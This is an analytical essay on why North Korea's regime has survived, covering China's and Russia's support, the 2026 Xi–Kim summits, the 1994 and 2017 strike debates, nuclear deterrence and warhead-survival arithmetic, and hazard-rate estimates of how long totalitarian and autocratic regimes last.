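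Kim gets more than money from Russia. The Lowy Institute essay argues that Moscow guarantees his security without objecting to his nuclear weapons, whereas Beijing has never supported them. Kim therefore has less need of a security guarantee from Washington, and less reason to give up anything for one. But Russia buys North Korean shells because it has been fighting a long war. Peace would probably reduce the orders, and North Korea would then depend even more on China.

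### Why China does not squeeze harder

China accounted for about 98% of North Korea's recorded trade in 2024, up from about 95% in 2019. It also supplies nearly all of the country's crude oil, so it could do more damage to North Korea's economy than every other government combined. In 2018, North Korea's recorded exports fell by 86% because China, which had bought most of them, enforced the bans.

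Kim could survive a moderate cut in Chinese trade, as his father survived the loss of Soviet and Chinese supplies in the 1990s. A cut severe enough to threaten his rule, such as a total cutoff, would also endanger China. It might bring down the state, sending refugees across the Yalu and leaving dozens of nuclear warheads without anyone reliably in control of them. It might also put an American ally on China's border, which Mao went to war to prevent in 1950. Kim can see these risks too, so he has little reason to fear that China would carry out such a threat.

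China's rivalry with the United States makes economic pressure on North Korea even less attractive to Beijing. 38 North's *Kim Jong Un Goes to China* (2018) observed that North Korea can divide the two powers as long as each sees the other as the bigger problem in Korea. When Kim began meeting South Korean and American leaders in 2018, Beijing worried that it was losing influence over him. According to Brookings (2019), Beijing repaired relations through a series of summits, although Kim showed no sign of giving up his weapons. After 2022, Kim could also turn to Russia. According to Scobell's *Xi visits Pyongyang and China rehabilitates North Korea* (2026), Beijing set aside its reservations about Kim because of Russia's renewed standing in the region and continued American strength. Kim's grandfather had benefited in much the same way after Moscow and Beijing fell out.

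### The visits of 2026

Xi Jinping went to Pyongyang on June 8, his first visit in seven years. It fell in the 65th anniversary year of the two countries' defense treaty, the only one China has (Long, *Beyond Denuclearization*, 2026). On the eve of his arrival, North Korea displayed its growing nuclear capabilities. 38 North's *Xi Jinping's Visit to Pyongyang* (2026) interprets this as a warning not to bring up disarmament. North Korea also moved closer to China's positions on Taiwan and Japan. Xi publicly proposed more military exchanges, but North Korea's account of the meeting omitted this.

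Kim made a one-day trip to the Chinese border city of Dandong in October and arrived in Beijing on December 1 for his state visit. Xi told him that China's support for his leadership "will remain unchanged" and called for better cross-border transport and more trade, according to Xinhua (*Xi holds talks with Kim*, 2026). Kim called relations with China "the most steadfast strategic choice". Neither government's account of the talks mentioned nuclear weapons (Seiler, *Kim Jong-un's State Visit*, 2026). Kim also toured the port of Tianjin and a dairy factory, and went home on December 4 (Zwirko, *Kim Jong Un returns to North Korea after four-day state visit*, 2026). Two days later, his state media described 2026 as the most significant year yet in relations with China (AsiaOne, *North Korea says China summit concludes most significant year in bilateral ties*, 2026).

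China used to state routinely that it wanted a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons, so its public silence on the subject was a concession to Kim Jong Un, though Xi may have raised it in private. China also seems in no hurry to make Kim negotiate. Patricia Kim of the Brookings Institution said in AsiaOne's *Hosting Kim for first state visit, Xi urges deeper China-North Korea ties* (2026) that Beijing could help bring Trump and Kim Jong Un together but felt no particular pressure to do so.

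### Whether China's leverage still limits Kim

One can reply that a patron's influence shows mainly in what its client avoids doing. North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 2017, although outsiders have predicted a seventh test for years. A test near the Chinese border would embarrass Beijing and shake Chinese towns, and China could punish it by slowing trade for a few months without risking a collapse. Kim also does not act as if he can ignore China, since he took care to please it over Taiwan and Japan and traveled there twice in about two months even though he had Russia's support.

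This reply is probably right about particular acts such as a nuclear test, though Kim may also have held back because he did not need another test or wanted to save one for a crisis. It is much less persuasive about the weapons program as a whole. Kim toured nuclear plants in November, and his state visit still went ahead. China seems to have more influence over his provocative acts than over how fast he builds his arsenal.

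China may also gain more by saving its leverage over North Korea for later. The Asia Society Policy Institute's *Xi Jinping and Kim Jong Un Meet in Pyongyang* suggests that Xi could mediate between Kim and Trump and ask Washington for something in return, such as less coordination with Japan over Taiwan. Xi is due to see Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

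## Why Iraq, Libya, Venezuela and Iran were attacked and North Korea was not

Since 2003, the United States and its allies have used force against the governments of Iraq, Libya, Venezuela and Iran, and each time the ruler ended up dead or in prison. North Korea's rulers have been at least as hostile to Washington, and American presidents have several times considered attacking them. But no foreign government has tried to remove them by force since the Korean War.

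### Four rulers removed by force

Saddam Hussein of Iraq had used chemical weapons and once tried to build a nuclear bomb. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, claiming he still had chemical and nuclear weapons programs. Inspectors who searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. France and Russia opposed the war at the United Nations but did not fight for him. His government fell within three weeks. American soldiers captured him that December, and Iraq's new government hanged him in 2006.

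Muammar Gaddafi of Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. In March 2011, when his army was close to crushing a rebellion, a Western-led coalition began bombing it, and NATO soon took over the campaign. China and Russia could have vetoed the Security Council resolution that authorized the bombing, but they abstained. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. The bombing probably succeeded only because rebels were already on the ground, and North Korea has never had any.

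Venezuela had no nuclear weapons program. In January 2026 American forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and most of his government stayed in place.

Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade but had not built a bomb. American aircraft struck its nuclear sites in June 2025. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the Americans hit roughly 1,000 targets on the first day and that both attackers had unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. The government survived, and a week later Khamenei's son Mojtaba was supreme leader, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*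 (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). Mojtaba had not appeared in public by July, and *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) describes a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making the decisions.

| State | Nuclear status | Outside protectors | What happened to the ruler | Whether the regime fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Former program, no weapons | None willing to fight | Captured, later executed | Yes |
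| Libya, 2011 | Gave up its program from 2003 | None willing to fight | Killed by rebels | Yes |
| Venezuela, 2026 | No program | China and Russia, in words only | Captured | No, his vice president took over |
| Iran, 2026 | Enriched uranium, no weapons | China and Russia, in words only | Killed | No |
| North Korea | About 60 warheads | Defense treaties with China and Russia | Still in power | Nobody attacked |

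None of the four had nuclear weapons, but that is weaker evidence than many people think that a bomb would have saved them. These states are in the table because they were attacked, and many other governments without nuclear weapons have quarreled with Washington for decades without an American attack. The United States did not bomb mainland Iran until 46 years after the 1979 revolution. The four also lacked other protections that North Korea had long before it had a bomb, and those protections mattered most in 1994.

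### The strike that Perry planned in 1994

In the spring of 1994, as operators at Yongbyon unloaded the fuel rods, the Pentagon planned to destroy the site with F-117 stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. The plant was above ground. William Perry, then defense secretary, said in a Los Angeles Times interview, *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017), that he had believed the attack would not spread radiation.

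Perry was more worried about what would follow. He and Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defense, also planned to mobilize hundreds of thousands of American troops for the war that the strike would probably start, according to Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*. *US foresaw a costly victory in war with NKorea in 1994* (Pennington, 2017) reports a Pentagon estimate that the first three months would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military personnel. The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* (2025) gives another estimate, of as many as 1 million military and civilian casualties on both sides. The two estimates do not fit together well, since they leave fewer than 460,000 casualties for the North Korean army and all civilians combined. But both were far too high to justify a raid on one reactor site.

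Perry expected to win the war, but South Korea's defense minister, Rhee Byong Tae, warned him that April that another war would leave South Korea "totally wiped out", according to a cable published by the National Security Archive.

The benefits of a strike were also modest. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said later that nobody thought a strike would end the nuclear program. The aim was to hurt North Korea enough to bring it back to negotiations.

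On June 16, Perry was briefing President Clinton on the plan for defending South Korea when Gallucci left to take a phone call from Jimmy Carter in Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung had offered to freeze Yongbyon, and Carter was about to announce the offer on CNN. White House officials were furious, but Clinton could hardly order an attack while a former president was describing a peace offer on television. The freeze became the basis of the Agreed Framework.

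The phone call probably did not stop a bombing raid. The Daily Beast reports that Perry reviewed the strike plan two days before the briefing, and that the briefing was about a possible North Korean attack. Perry has said that he decided against the strike because North Korea would have retaliated against the South.

South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, also took credit for preventing the strike. According to his memoir, cited in *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (Park and Kidron, 2026), he summoned the American ambassador and then told Clinton that war would be a sin "before history and the Korean people". Fourteen years later, he privately told an American diplomat that he regretted opposing the strike. He and Perry may each have exaggerated their own part, but both gave the harm to South Korea as the reason for holding back.

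### What artillery could deter

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. In 1994 North Korea relied mainly on artillery to do this. Seoul, a city of about 10 million people, is only about 50 kilometers from the border, and North Korea had hundreds of artillery pieces hidden along it. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* adds that outsiders believed North Korea had a large stock of chemical weapons. The guns could not win a war, but to deter an attack they only had to be able to do terrible damage to Seoul before allied aircraft destroyed them.

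Kim Il Sung might not have shelled Seoul in reply to a small raid. Doing so would have started a war that he was likely to lose, so he might have preferred to accept the loss of one reactor. Gallucci thought a strike could easily have led to war, but neither he nor anyone else in Washington could know.

North Korea's guns also threatened South Koreans much more than Americans at home, so they protected the country only as long as Washington cared what happened to its ally. An American president who cared less, or a South Korean president willing to take the risk, might have decided differently.

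### The crisis of 2017

George W. Bush considered using force against North Korea in 2002, and Donald Trump did in 2017. According to CSIS's *Preemptive Strikes, Deterrence, and Denuclearization*, presidents rejected it each time because even a conventional fight might escalate beyond their control, and because they doubted that an attack would make North Korea give up its nuclear program. Presidents also considered killing the country's leaders but decided against it because it might start a war, according to Kuhn's summary of Joel Wit's book *Fallout*.

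In August 2017 Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". In late November it tested a missile that could probably reach the whole American mainland. The United States and South Korea then held an exercise with more than 200 aircraft, and North Korea's foreign ministry said the only remaining question was when war would break out. American newspapers reported that some officials favored a "bloody nose", a limited strike meant to frighten Kim Jong Un without starting a war. Most of the planning is still secret, so it is hard to tell how close Trump came to ordering a strike.

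A limited strike works only if the other side recognizes that it is limited. In April 2017 Perry said that North Korea would probably answer one with a conventional attack on the South, the allies would respond, and the fighting would grow. Once North Korea's leaders saw that they were losing and would fall from power, they might use nuclear weapons in desperation. In December he warned that such a war could cause casualties comparable to those of a world war, even if China and Russia stayed out.

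In 1994 General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, advised Clinton that one or two North Korean bombs might "add to the carnage" of a war but would not change the result. By 2017 North Korea had more bombs and better missiles, which threatened American bases and Japan, and perhaps American cities. Kim Jong Un therefore no longer had to rely on Washington's concern for Seoul to deter an attack. Even defeating North Korea had become dangerous, because its government could still fire a missile after losing its army.

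### How many warheads would survive

An attacker would want to destroy every warhead before Kim could use any. Suppose a surprise attack is so good that each warhead has only a 5% chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* warheads survives is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one warhead and about 92% for fifty. To reduce this risk to 10% with fifty warheads, an attacker would need about a 99.8% chance of destroying each one.

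Assuming that each warhead's survival is independent makes a large arsenal look safer than it may be. One intelligence success could expose many warheads at once, for example if the Americans were reading the messages that tell launch crews where to go. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attacker has such intelligence and destroys everything, and a 10% chance that it does not and each warhead has a 50% chance of surviving. Any single warhead still has a 5% chance of surviving, but adding more warheads helps much less than it would if their survival were independent.

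| Warheads | Chance that at least one survives, if independent | The same chance, if one secret can expose them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% |

The Iran war gave some evidence on whether North Korea's missile launchers would survive an attack, though it is hard to interpret. North Korea relies on moving and hiding its launchers, and 38 North notes that well-hidden mobile launchers have usually survived even when the enemy controlled the air. Israel and the United States claim to have destroyed hundreds of Iranian launchers in 2025 and 2026, but outsiders do not know how many of those Iran had dispersed and camouflaged. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* emphasizes that enough launchers and underground depots survived for Iran to keep firing. Both accounts could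 be right. Destroying most of an enemy's launchers is a major success in a conventional war, but it may not be enough against an enemy with nuclear weapons.

To destroy a city, a surviving warhead also needs a working missile, a crew and an order to fire, and it has to get past missile defenses, which performed well against Iran. But even a 10% chance of losing Seoul or Los Angeles would probably deter most presidents. Shared weaknesses could therefore greatly reduce North Korea's chance of striking back without making an attack on it attractive.

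### The law on automatic retaliation

The most obvious shared weakness is Kim, since by law only he can decide to use nuclear weapons. If an attack killed him or cut his communications before he gave the order, North Korea might not launch any warheads, even if all of them survived.

According to *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022), a law of September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan drawn up in advance, if an attack endangers the command system. The law also allows North Korea to strike first in several loosely defined situations, including when it judges that a fatal attack on important targets is imminent.

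In March 2026 North Korea revised its constitution, and some news reports, including Kuhn's, said it now included the plan for automatic retaliation. The News quoted a "revised Article 3" of the nuclear law, but the 2022 law already contained nearly the same words. According to the text in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), the new constitution's article on nuclear command puts Kim in command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate their use to a state nuclear command organization. It does not mention automatic retaliation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says this probably just wrote down existing plans.

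Outsiders do not know how automatic North Korea's nuclear response would be. It probably depends on officers with advance orders, who would have to decide whether to start a nuclear war for a leader who might already be dead. Some might prefer to surrender. Letting officers launch without Kim also conflicts with the family's efforts to prevent coups, because it gives them a power that the Kims have tried hard to keep to themselves. Kim may therefore have delegated less than the law suggests, but an attacker could not safely assume so.

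Washington and Seoul have long promised that any North Korean nuclear attack would bring "the end of that regime". Bennett thinks the Iran war makes this promise less believable. The attackers had excellent intelligence and killed many senior Iranians, but the system of government survived. Intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be as good. Trying to kill Kim might also set off the nuclear strike that the promise is meant to prevent.

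Killing Kim Jong Un might be more likely to end his regime than killing Khamenei was to end Iran's, but it would also be much more dangerous. The Korea Economic Institute points out that Iran's clergy, Revolutionary Guards and regular army are separate institutions that could carry on without Khamenei. In North Korea, power comes from Kim alone, and his teenage daughter probably could not replace him.

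### What Pyongyang and others learned from Iran

On March 1, North Korea's foreign ministry condemned the attack on Iran as a "shameless rogue act" but did not name Trump. On March 23, Kim told his parliament that world events taught "what the true guarantee of a state's existence and peace is" (Kapoor, 2026, *North Korea's Kim Jong Un doubles down on nuclear program*). He said nuclear weapons had prevented war and let the country concentrate on its economy, and refused to trade them for aid or security guarantees (RTHK, 2026). In June, a meeting of party leaders called nuclear expansion the only correct course, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti.

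Kim had said much the same for years, so the speech does not show that the war changed his mind. CSIS similarly judged that the June 2025 strikes on Iran left the odds of disarmament "no better or worse". The historian Andrei Lankov thought the 2026 war mattered more. In DW's *North Korea watches and learns as US attacks Iran* (2026), he called it "the last nail" in the coffin of disarmament.

Other analysts thought the war might frighten Kim. In The Korea Times' *After Iran strikes, N. Korea sees decapitation threat as ‘much more real’*, Cha Du-hyeogn of the Asan Institute said North Korea's elite might learn two conflicting lessons. The war would confirm that the country must keep its nuclear weapons, but also suggest that Trump could remove a leader who had them. The evidence doesn't support the second lesson, since neither Khamenei nor Maduro had nuclear weapons. Experts in the same article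 also thought North Korea had learned not to rely on China or Russia, which had given Iran and Venezuela only diplomatic support. But China and Russia have made stronger promises to North Korea than they had made to Iran or Venezuela.

Analysts also disagreed about whether fear would make Kim negotiate. In The Star's *Is North Korean leader Kim Jong Un rattled* (2026), Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University thought it would not, because Iran had been negotiating when it was attacked. Yang Moo-jin of the University of North Korean Studies thought Kim might start trying not to displease Trump. So far Lim seems closer to right, since Kim did not publicly answer Trump's offer of a meeting in November. Kim seems worried about his safety. According to South Korea's unification ministry, by January, before the war, he had replaced the commanders of three of the four units that protect him.

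The American government has given another reason for attacking Iran but not North Korea. On November 12 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Kim wants nuclear weapons to keep his regime in power, whereas Iran wanted to expand, according to *Rubio says Kim Jong Un wants nukes for regime survival* (Jooheon Kim, 2026). There is some truth in this, as North Korea has not invaded the South since 1950. But Rubio was defending a war against Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, and Washington has an interest in describing North Korea, which it cannot safely attack, as the less ambitious country.

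### Whether North Korea needed the bomb

Nobody attacked North Korea in the 53 years between the armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006, and this is the best argument that it did not need nuclear weapons to survive. North Korea provoked the United States during that time. In 1968 it seized an American spy ship, the USS *Pueblo*. President Lyndon Johnson considered a blockade, ground attacks and even nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive, but used none of them. On this view, mountains, artillery near Seoul and the risk of war with China are enough to explain why nobody attacked.

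Perry and Ashton Carter made part of this argument in *The Crisis Last Time*, published in The New York Times in 2003. They wrote that Washington could tell North Korea it did not need weapons of mass destruction, because its conventional forces already made war "a distinctly unpleasant prospect". In March 2026 Lim Jae-cheon of Korea University gave the South Korean outlet iNews24 several reasons to doubt that the United States would attack. Two of them, Seoul's likely opposition and possible military help from China and Russia, would apply even if North Korea had no nuclear weapons.

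Park and Kidron think the decisive factor was how much the neighbors were willing to suffer. Israel accepted the consequences of using force, and this stopped nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran. South Korea refused to accept them, and North Korea got the bomb. This fits what Kim Young-sam did in 1994. But South Korea was less willing partly because it had more to lose. Its capital was within range of massed artillery, while Iran had to reach Israel with missiles from more than 1,000 kilometers away, and Israel could shoot many of them down.

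There was also some nuclear deterrence before 2006. Gallucci recalled that by 1994 American intelligence thought it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two bombs. That possibility does not seem to have been decisive, since the officials involved talked mostly about conventional war. But it means the clearest evidence for the rival view comes from before the 1990s, when the Soviet Union was also protecting North Korea.

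Comparing North Korea with Iran cannot show whether nuclear weapons or artillery protected North Korea from attack, because Iran had neither a bomb nor an enemy capital within range of its artillery. The nuclear program also created much of the danger it now protects against. The United States planned strikes in 1994 because of the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and the crisis of 2017 was about missiles that could carry warheads to the United States. Without the program, the United States might have had little reason to attack.

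North Korea's artillery, South Korea's fears and China were probably enough to prevent an attack before 2006, and nuclear weapons have probably made one much less likely since. The older protections depended on choices that other governments could change. China could have decided to stay out of a war, and a South Korean president could have approved a strike, as Kim Young-sam later wished he had. Nuclear weapons would still deter an attack if either happened. They do not prevent every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, but no foreign army has overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state.

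It is also much too late for the raid that Perry planned. In 1994 the plutonium that worried Washington most was at one site above ground. North Korea now has dozens of warheads and enrichment plants in several places. CSIS quotes an American intelligence assessment that the country's underground facilities are the largest and most fortified in the world.

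## What one survivor does to the historical odds

The Kims have outlasted an invasion, a famine, plots, bargains, sanctions and several plans to attack them. How much their survival should change expectations about totalitarian regimes in general depends on how many others there have been, how long they lasted, and how one counts a regime still in power.

### Counting a regime that has not ended

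Averaging the lifetimes of only those totalitarian regimes that have ended underestimates how long such regimes last, because it leaves out the ones still in power. A doctor would make the same mistake by averaging survival times only for patients who had already died. Counting North Korea as if it had ended in 2026 is better but still gives too low an answer, since its final age will be at least 78 and may be much more.

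Statisticians account for regimes that have not ended by counting endings and years in power separately. A regime could end in any year it is in power, so dividing the number of endings by the total number of years gives the *hazard rate*, the chance that a regime still standing at the start of a year ends during it. A regime that is still in power adds years to the total but no ending.

### Six regimes and 186 years

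The comparison here covers six regimes that most people would call totalitarian. A regime counts as ended if it fell, or if its ruler died and his successors relaxed his rule.

| Regime | Years in power | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany, 1933–1945 | 12 | Foreign armies |
| Stalin's rule, 1929–1953 | 24 | His death |
| Mao's rule, 1949–1976 | 27 | His death |
| Khmer Rouge, 1975–1979 | 4 | A Vietnamese invasion |
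| Enver Hoxha's Albania, 1944–1985 | 41 | His death |
| North Korea, from 1948 | 78 | Still in power |

None of the five regimes that ended fell to a popular revolt. They lasted 21.6 years on average. Including North Korea, there are five endings in 186 combined years of rule, or about a 2.7% chance of ending in any given year, which implies an average life of about 37 years.

If the hazard stays constant, the chance that a given regime lasts 78 years is e^(−0.0269 × 78), or about 12%. But people discuss North Korea because it is the one that lasted, so it is fairer to use the chance that at least one of the six would last that long, which is 1 − (1 − 0.123)⁶, or about 55%. One survivor like this is therefore roughly what we should expect, even if North Korea had no special advantage.

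This reasoning is somewhat circular, because North Korea's own 78 years helped lower the hazard. Without them the hazard is 5 in 108, or about 4.6% a year. At that rate a given regime has only a 3% chance of lasting 78 years, and the chance that at least one of six does so is about 15%, which makes North Korea's survival look fairly surprising but not astonishing.

Five endings are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. A conventional 95% range for the chance that such a regime ends in a given year runs from about 0.9% to 6.3%. About half of all such regimes would last 78 years at the low end of that range, and fewer than one in a hundred would at the high end.

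### Changing the list

The table compares three men's reigns with a dynasty, which seems unfair. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 38 years after Stalin died, and the Chinese Communist Party still rules China. The coding is defensible because killing and terror fell sharply after Stalin and Mao, while UN investigators found no such improvement in North Korea. Albania is a more doubtful case because Hoxha's party kept control until 1991.

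If a regime ends only when its party loses power, the Soviet Union lasted 74 years, communist Albania lasted 47, and communist China has lasted 77 so far. The next table shows how this definition changes the odds, and how adding Mussolini's Italy, at 21 years, affects them. The last column includes North Korea in every row.

| Coding | Endings | Years | Hazard per year | Chance that one regime lasts 78 years | Chance that at least one does |
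|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 5 | 186 | 2.7% | 12% | 55% |
| Rate calculated without North Korea | 5 | 108 | 4.6% | 3% | 15% |
| First list plus Mussolini's Italy | 6 | 207 | 2.9% | 10% | 54% |
| Party rule instead of reigns | 4 | 292 | 1.4% | 34% | 92% |

Adding one more short-lived regime barely changes the odds, but the definition of an ending affects them a great deal. One could also count each Kim's rule as a separate regime. Kim Il Sung ruled for 46 years, Kim Jong Il for 17, and Kim Jong Un has ruled for 15. That makes 7 endings in the same 186 years, or 3.8% a year, and removes the 78-year survivor from the list. Calling North Korea exceptional therefore assumes that a change of ruler does not end a regime.

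### What a promise without a date is worth

At a hazard of 2.7% a year, a current regime has about a 24% chance of ending within ten years, 74% within fifty and 93% within a hundred. Given unlimited time, it is certain to end, but so is a regime with a hazard of 0.1% a year, and half of such regimes would last more than about 690 years. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how long anyone will have to wait from the claim that all regimes end eventually.

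North Korea's survival is therefore consistent with that claim. It refutes only versions that set a short time limit, such as the claim that no totalitarian regime can last more than fifty years.

The regime's eventual end is certain only if the hazard doesn't shrink too fast. Suppose the hazard starts at 2.7% and falls by 3% of its value every year. The yearly hazards then never add up to more than 0.9, and the regime has about a 40% chance of never ending. This is one way to express *lock-in*, the condition in which a regime becomes very unlikely to be displaced.

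Old regimes often have lower hazards than young ones, but that does not prove that regimes become safer with age. Suppose half of all new regimes are fragile, with a hazard of 10% a year, and half are sturdy, with a hazard of 1%. After twenty years, about 14% of the fragile ones and 82% of the sturdy ones remain. The average hazard has fallen from 5.5% for all the new regimes to 2.3% for the survivors, although no individual regime's hazard has changed. On this view, North Korea was probably sturdy from early on, and its age is no reason to think it is overdue to fall.

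### How long other autocracies last

Six regimes are a very small sample, and political scientists have much larger ones. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) lists 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the formal or informal rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences how they are chosen and what policies they adopt. By this definition, a regime continues when one insider replaces another, so the Kims have run a single regime since 1948.

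The median regime in the data lasted 14 years, but the median for military or personalist regimes was only 8 (in a personalist regime, one man controls policy and appointments). Of the 280 regimes, 54 were still in power in 2010, so about 226 ended over 4,587 regime-years, a rate of 4.9% a year. If that rate were constant, the median regime would last about 14 years, which matches the median in the data.

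In a sample this large, one survivor hardly changes the estimate. Removing North Korea raises the hazard from 4.9% to 5.0%, whereas removing it from the list of six raised it from 2.7% to 4.6%. North Korea therefore has a large effect only if totalitarian regimes are treated as a distinct kind of government, which leaves few cases, rather than as autocracies like any other. If all 280 regimes faced a constant 4.9% hazard, about six of them would reach the age of 78.

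But autocracies fail at very different rates. Geddes and colleagues found that about 13% of military regimes failed each year, compared with only about 2% of monarchies. At a constant 13%, the chance of lasting 78 years is about 1 in 25,000. At 2%, it is about 21%. North Korea has a ruling party, a huge army, one-man rule and a family that passes down power, so a forecaster could justify several choices of *reference class*, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. Its resemblance to monarchies seems important because a known heir removes one common reason for a power struggle. However, the sample contained only 19 monarchies, 7 of which were still in power.

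More than half of the regime breakdowns in these data led to another autocracy. When a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion brought a regime down, democracy followed less than one time in five. Counting every breakdown as a successful check therefore includes many cases in which one set of autocrats replaced another.

### Longer records and bad years

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) opens with the claim "All political regimes eventually die." It covers more than 1,900 regimes, democracies included, from 1789 to 2016. Its chart of how regimes ended includes the category "still exists". The long record makes the claim very plausible, but Djuve, Knutsen and Wig could not have observed it for the regimes in that category.

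Djuve and colleagues also set a lower threshold than Geddes and colleagues for what counts as a change of regime. For the years and countries that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues counted 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues counted 925 regimes. For example, Geddes and colleagues treated Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one monarchy, while Djuve and colleagues divided that period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. The average life of a regime thus depends partly on how large a change researchers require before they count a new one.

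The record of regime breakdowns also casts doubt on the assumption of a constant hazard. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of regimes broke down each year. In 1848, the year of revolutions in Europe, about 20% did, and the rate was nearly as high just after each world war. If regimes tend to fall together, the six in the worked example were not independent, and the chance that at least one would survive was somewhat lower than 55%. Communist rule in the Soviet Union and Albania ended in the same year. North Korea survived that wave, which is more impressive than surviving a quiet decade.

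Djuve and colleagues found that regimes are more likely to break down when they are poor, when their economies grow slowly or shrink, and when they mix democratic and autocratic features. North Korea has been very poor, and its economy has often grown slowly or shrunk, but it has never been a mixed regime, which may have helped it survive. Mixed regimes may be weaker because they repress their opponents too little to deter them but don't give them enough influence to satisfy them.

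### Regimes that came out of revolution and war

The autocracies that last longest tend to begin in violent revolution. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) studied regimes since 1900 to try to explain why. They found that revolutionary autocracies averaged nearly 40 years in power and others only 15, according to The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020). Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, two of the four researchers, later wrote that revolutionary regimes broke down at "barely a fifth" of the yearly rate of others, as quoted by Democracy Paradox (2022).

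A regime with a fifth of the hazard should last about five times as long, but 40 years is less than three times 15. Most of the difference is probably due to regimes that are still in power, such as the communist regimes of China, Cuba and Vietnam. Averaging their years so far understates how long they will last, but the hazard rate does not have that problem.

According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The durability of violent revolution* (2020), revolutionary governments tend to face extraordinary military threats, which lead them to build cohesive ruling parties and strong, loyal security forces and to destroy rival centers of power. The resulting regimes can survive economic failure and outside pressure for decades.

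North Korea may not belong in this group. Kim Il Sung had been a guerrilla, but Soviet troops put him in power, and Lachapelle and colleagues classify foreign-installed communist regimes separately from revolutionary ones. Judged by its origin alone, North Korea resembles the communist governments of Eastern Europe, most of which fell in 1989.

The explanation fits North Korea much better than the label does. The Korean War nearly destroyed the state two years after its founding, and by 1958 Kim had removed the rival factions from the leadership. If the theory is right, the war he started may have helped make his rule durable. One case is not enough to establish that, and the theory may fit North Korea partly because scholars developed it with long-lived communist states in mind.

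North Korea's odds of surviving this long depend heavily on whether it is classed as a revolutionary regime. If such regimes have about a 1% chance of falling each year, a fifth of the rate for autocracies in general, then by a rough calculation about 46% of them should last 78 years, and North Korea's age needs no further explanation.

### Caplan's argument about heirs

None of these rates explains why totalitarian regimes in particular should fall. The economist Bryan Caplan tried to explain this in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In extracts he had posted on Econlib (2005), he began by noting that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asked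 whether this short duration was "inherent or accidental". If it was accidental, later rulers might learn to avoid it.

He answers that a totalitarian regime that avoids military defeat can last only if each ruler hands power to someone equally committed. But as long as freer societies exist, the regime has to learn from them or fall dangerously behind. In learning about them, future leaders see that others live better and lose faith in the system. In 80,000 Hours' summary of the argument, news of richer societies has given successors both the knowledge and the incentive to govern differently.

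Caplan concluded that the great dangers are technology that solves the problem of succession, and movement toward a world government, which would leave no freer society for comparison. In a passage he reposted on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. The 80,000 Hours page described the risk of perpetual totalitarianism as much lower.

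### The argument tested on the Kims

North Korea should be a hard case for Caplan, because it has had two successions and borders one of the richest and freest societies in Asia. Neither heir dismantled the system, but surviving two successions is less remarkable than it sounds. Geddes and colleagues found that about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, so an ordinary autocracy would have roughly a 30% chance of surviving two in a row. The chance is presumably better when the old ruler dies in office after naming an heir, as Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il both did.

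Caplan's supporters could reply that North Korea confirms part of the argument. If outside influences weaken totalitarian rule, a state that keeps them out should last longer, and no state has tried harder to keep them out. But the people at the top, who are best placed to change the country, have always been among those who know most about life elsewhere. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, and children of the elite watch American films.

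Knowing that others are richer does not seem enough to make an heir reform. A Soviet leader could hope to keep his country and his comforts after loosening the party's control, but North Korea's elite has "everything to lose from change", according to notes for an El Podcast interview with the historian Fyodor Tertitskiy. South Korea's success may therefore be as likely to frighten a future leader into keeping the system as to tempt him to abandon it.

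The other half of the dilemma also looks weaker than it did in 2008. North Korea fell far behind its rivals, but this proved less dangerous than Caplan expected. It could still build nuclear weapons and find patrons, and it did not have to match South Korea's economy to deter an attack. Economic backwardness was probably more dangerous for the Soviet Union, which was competing with the United States all over the world.

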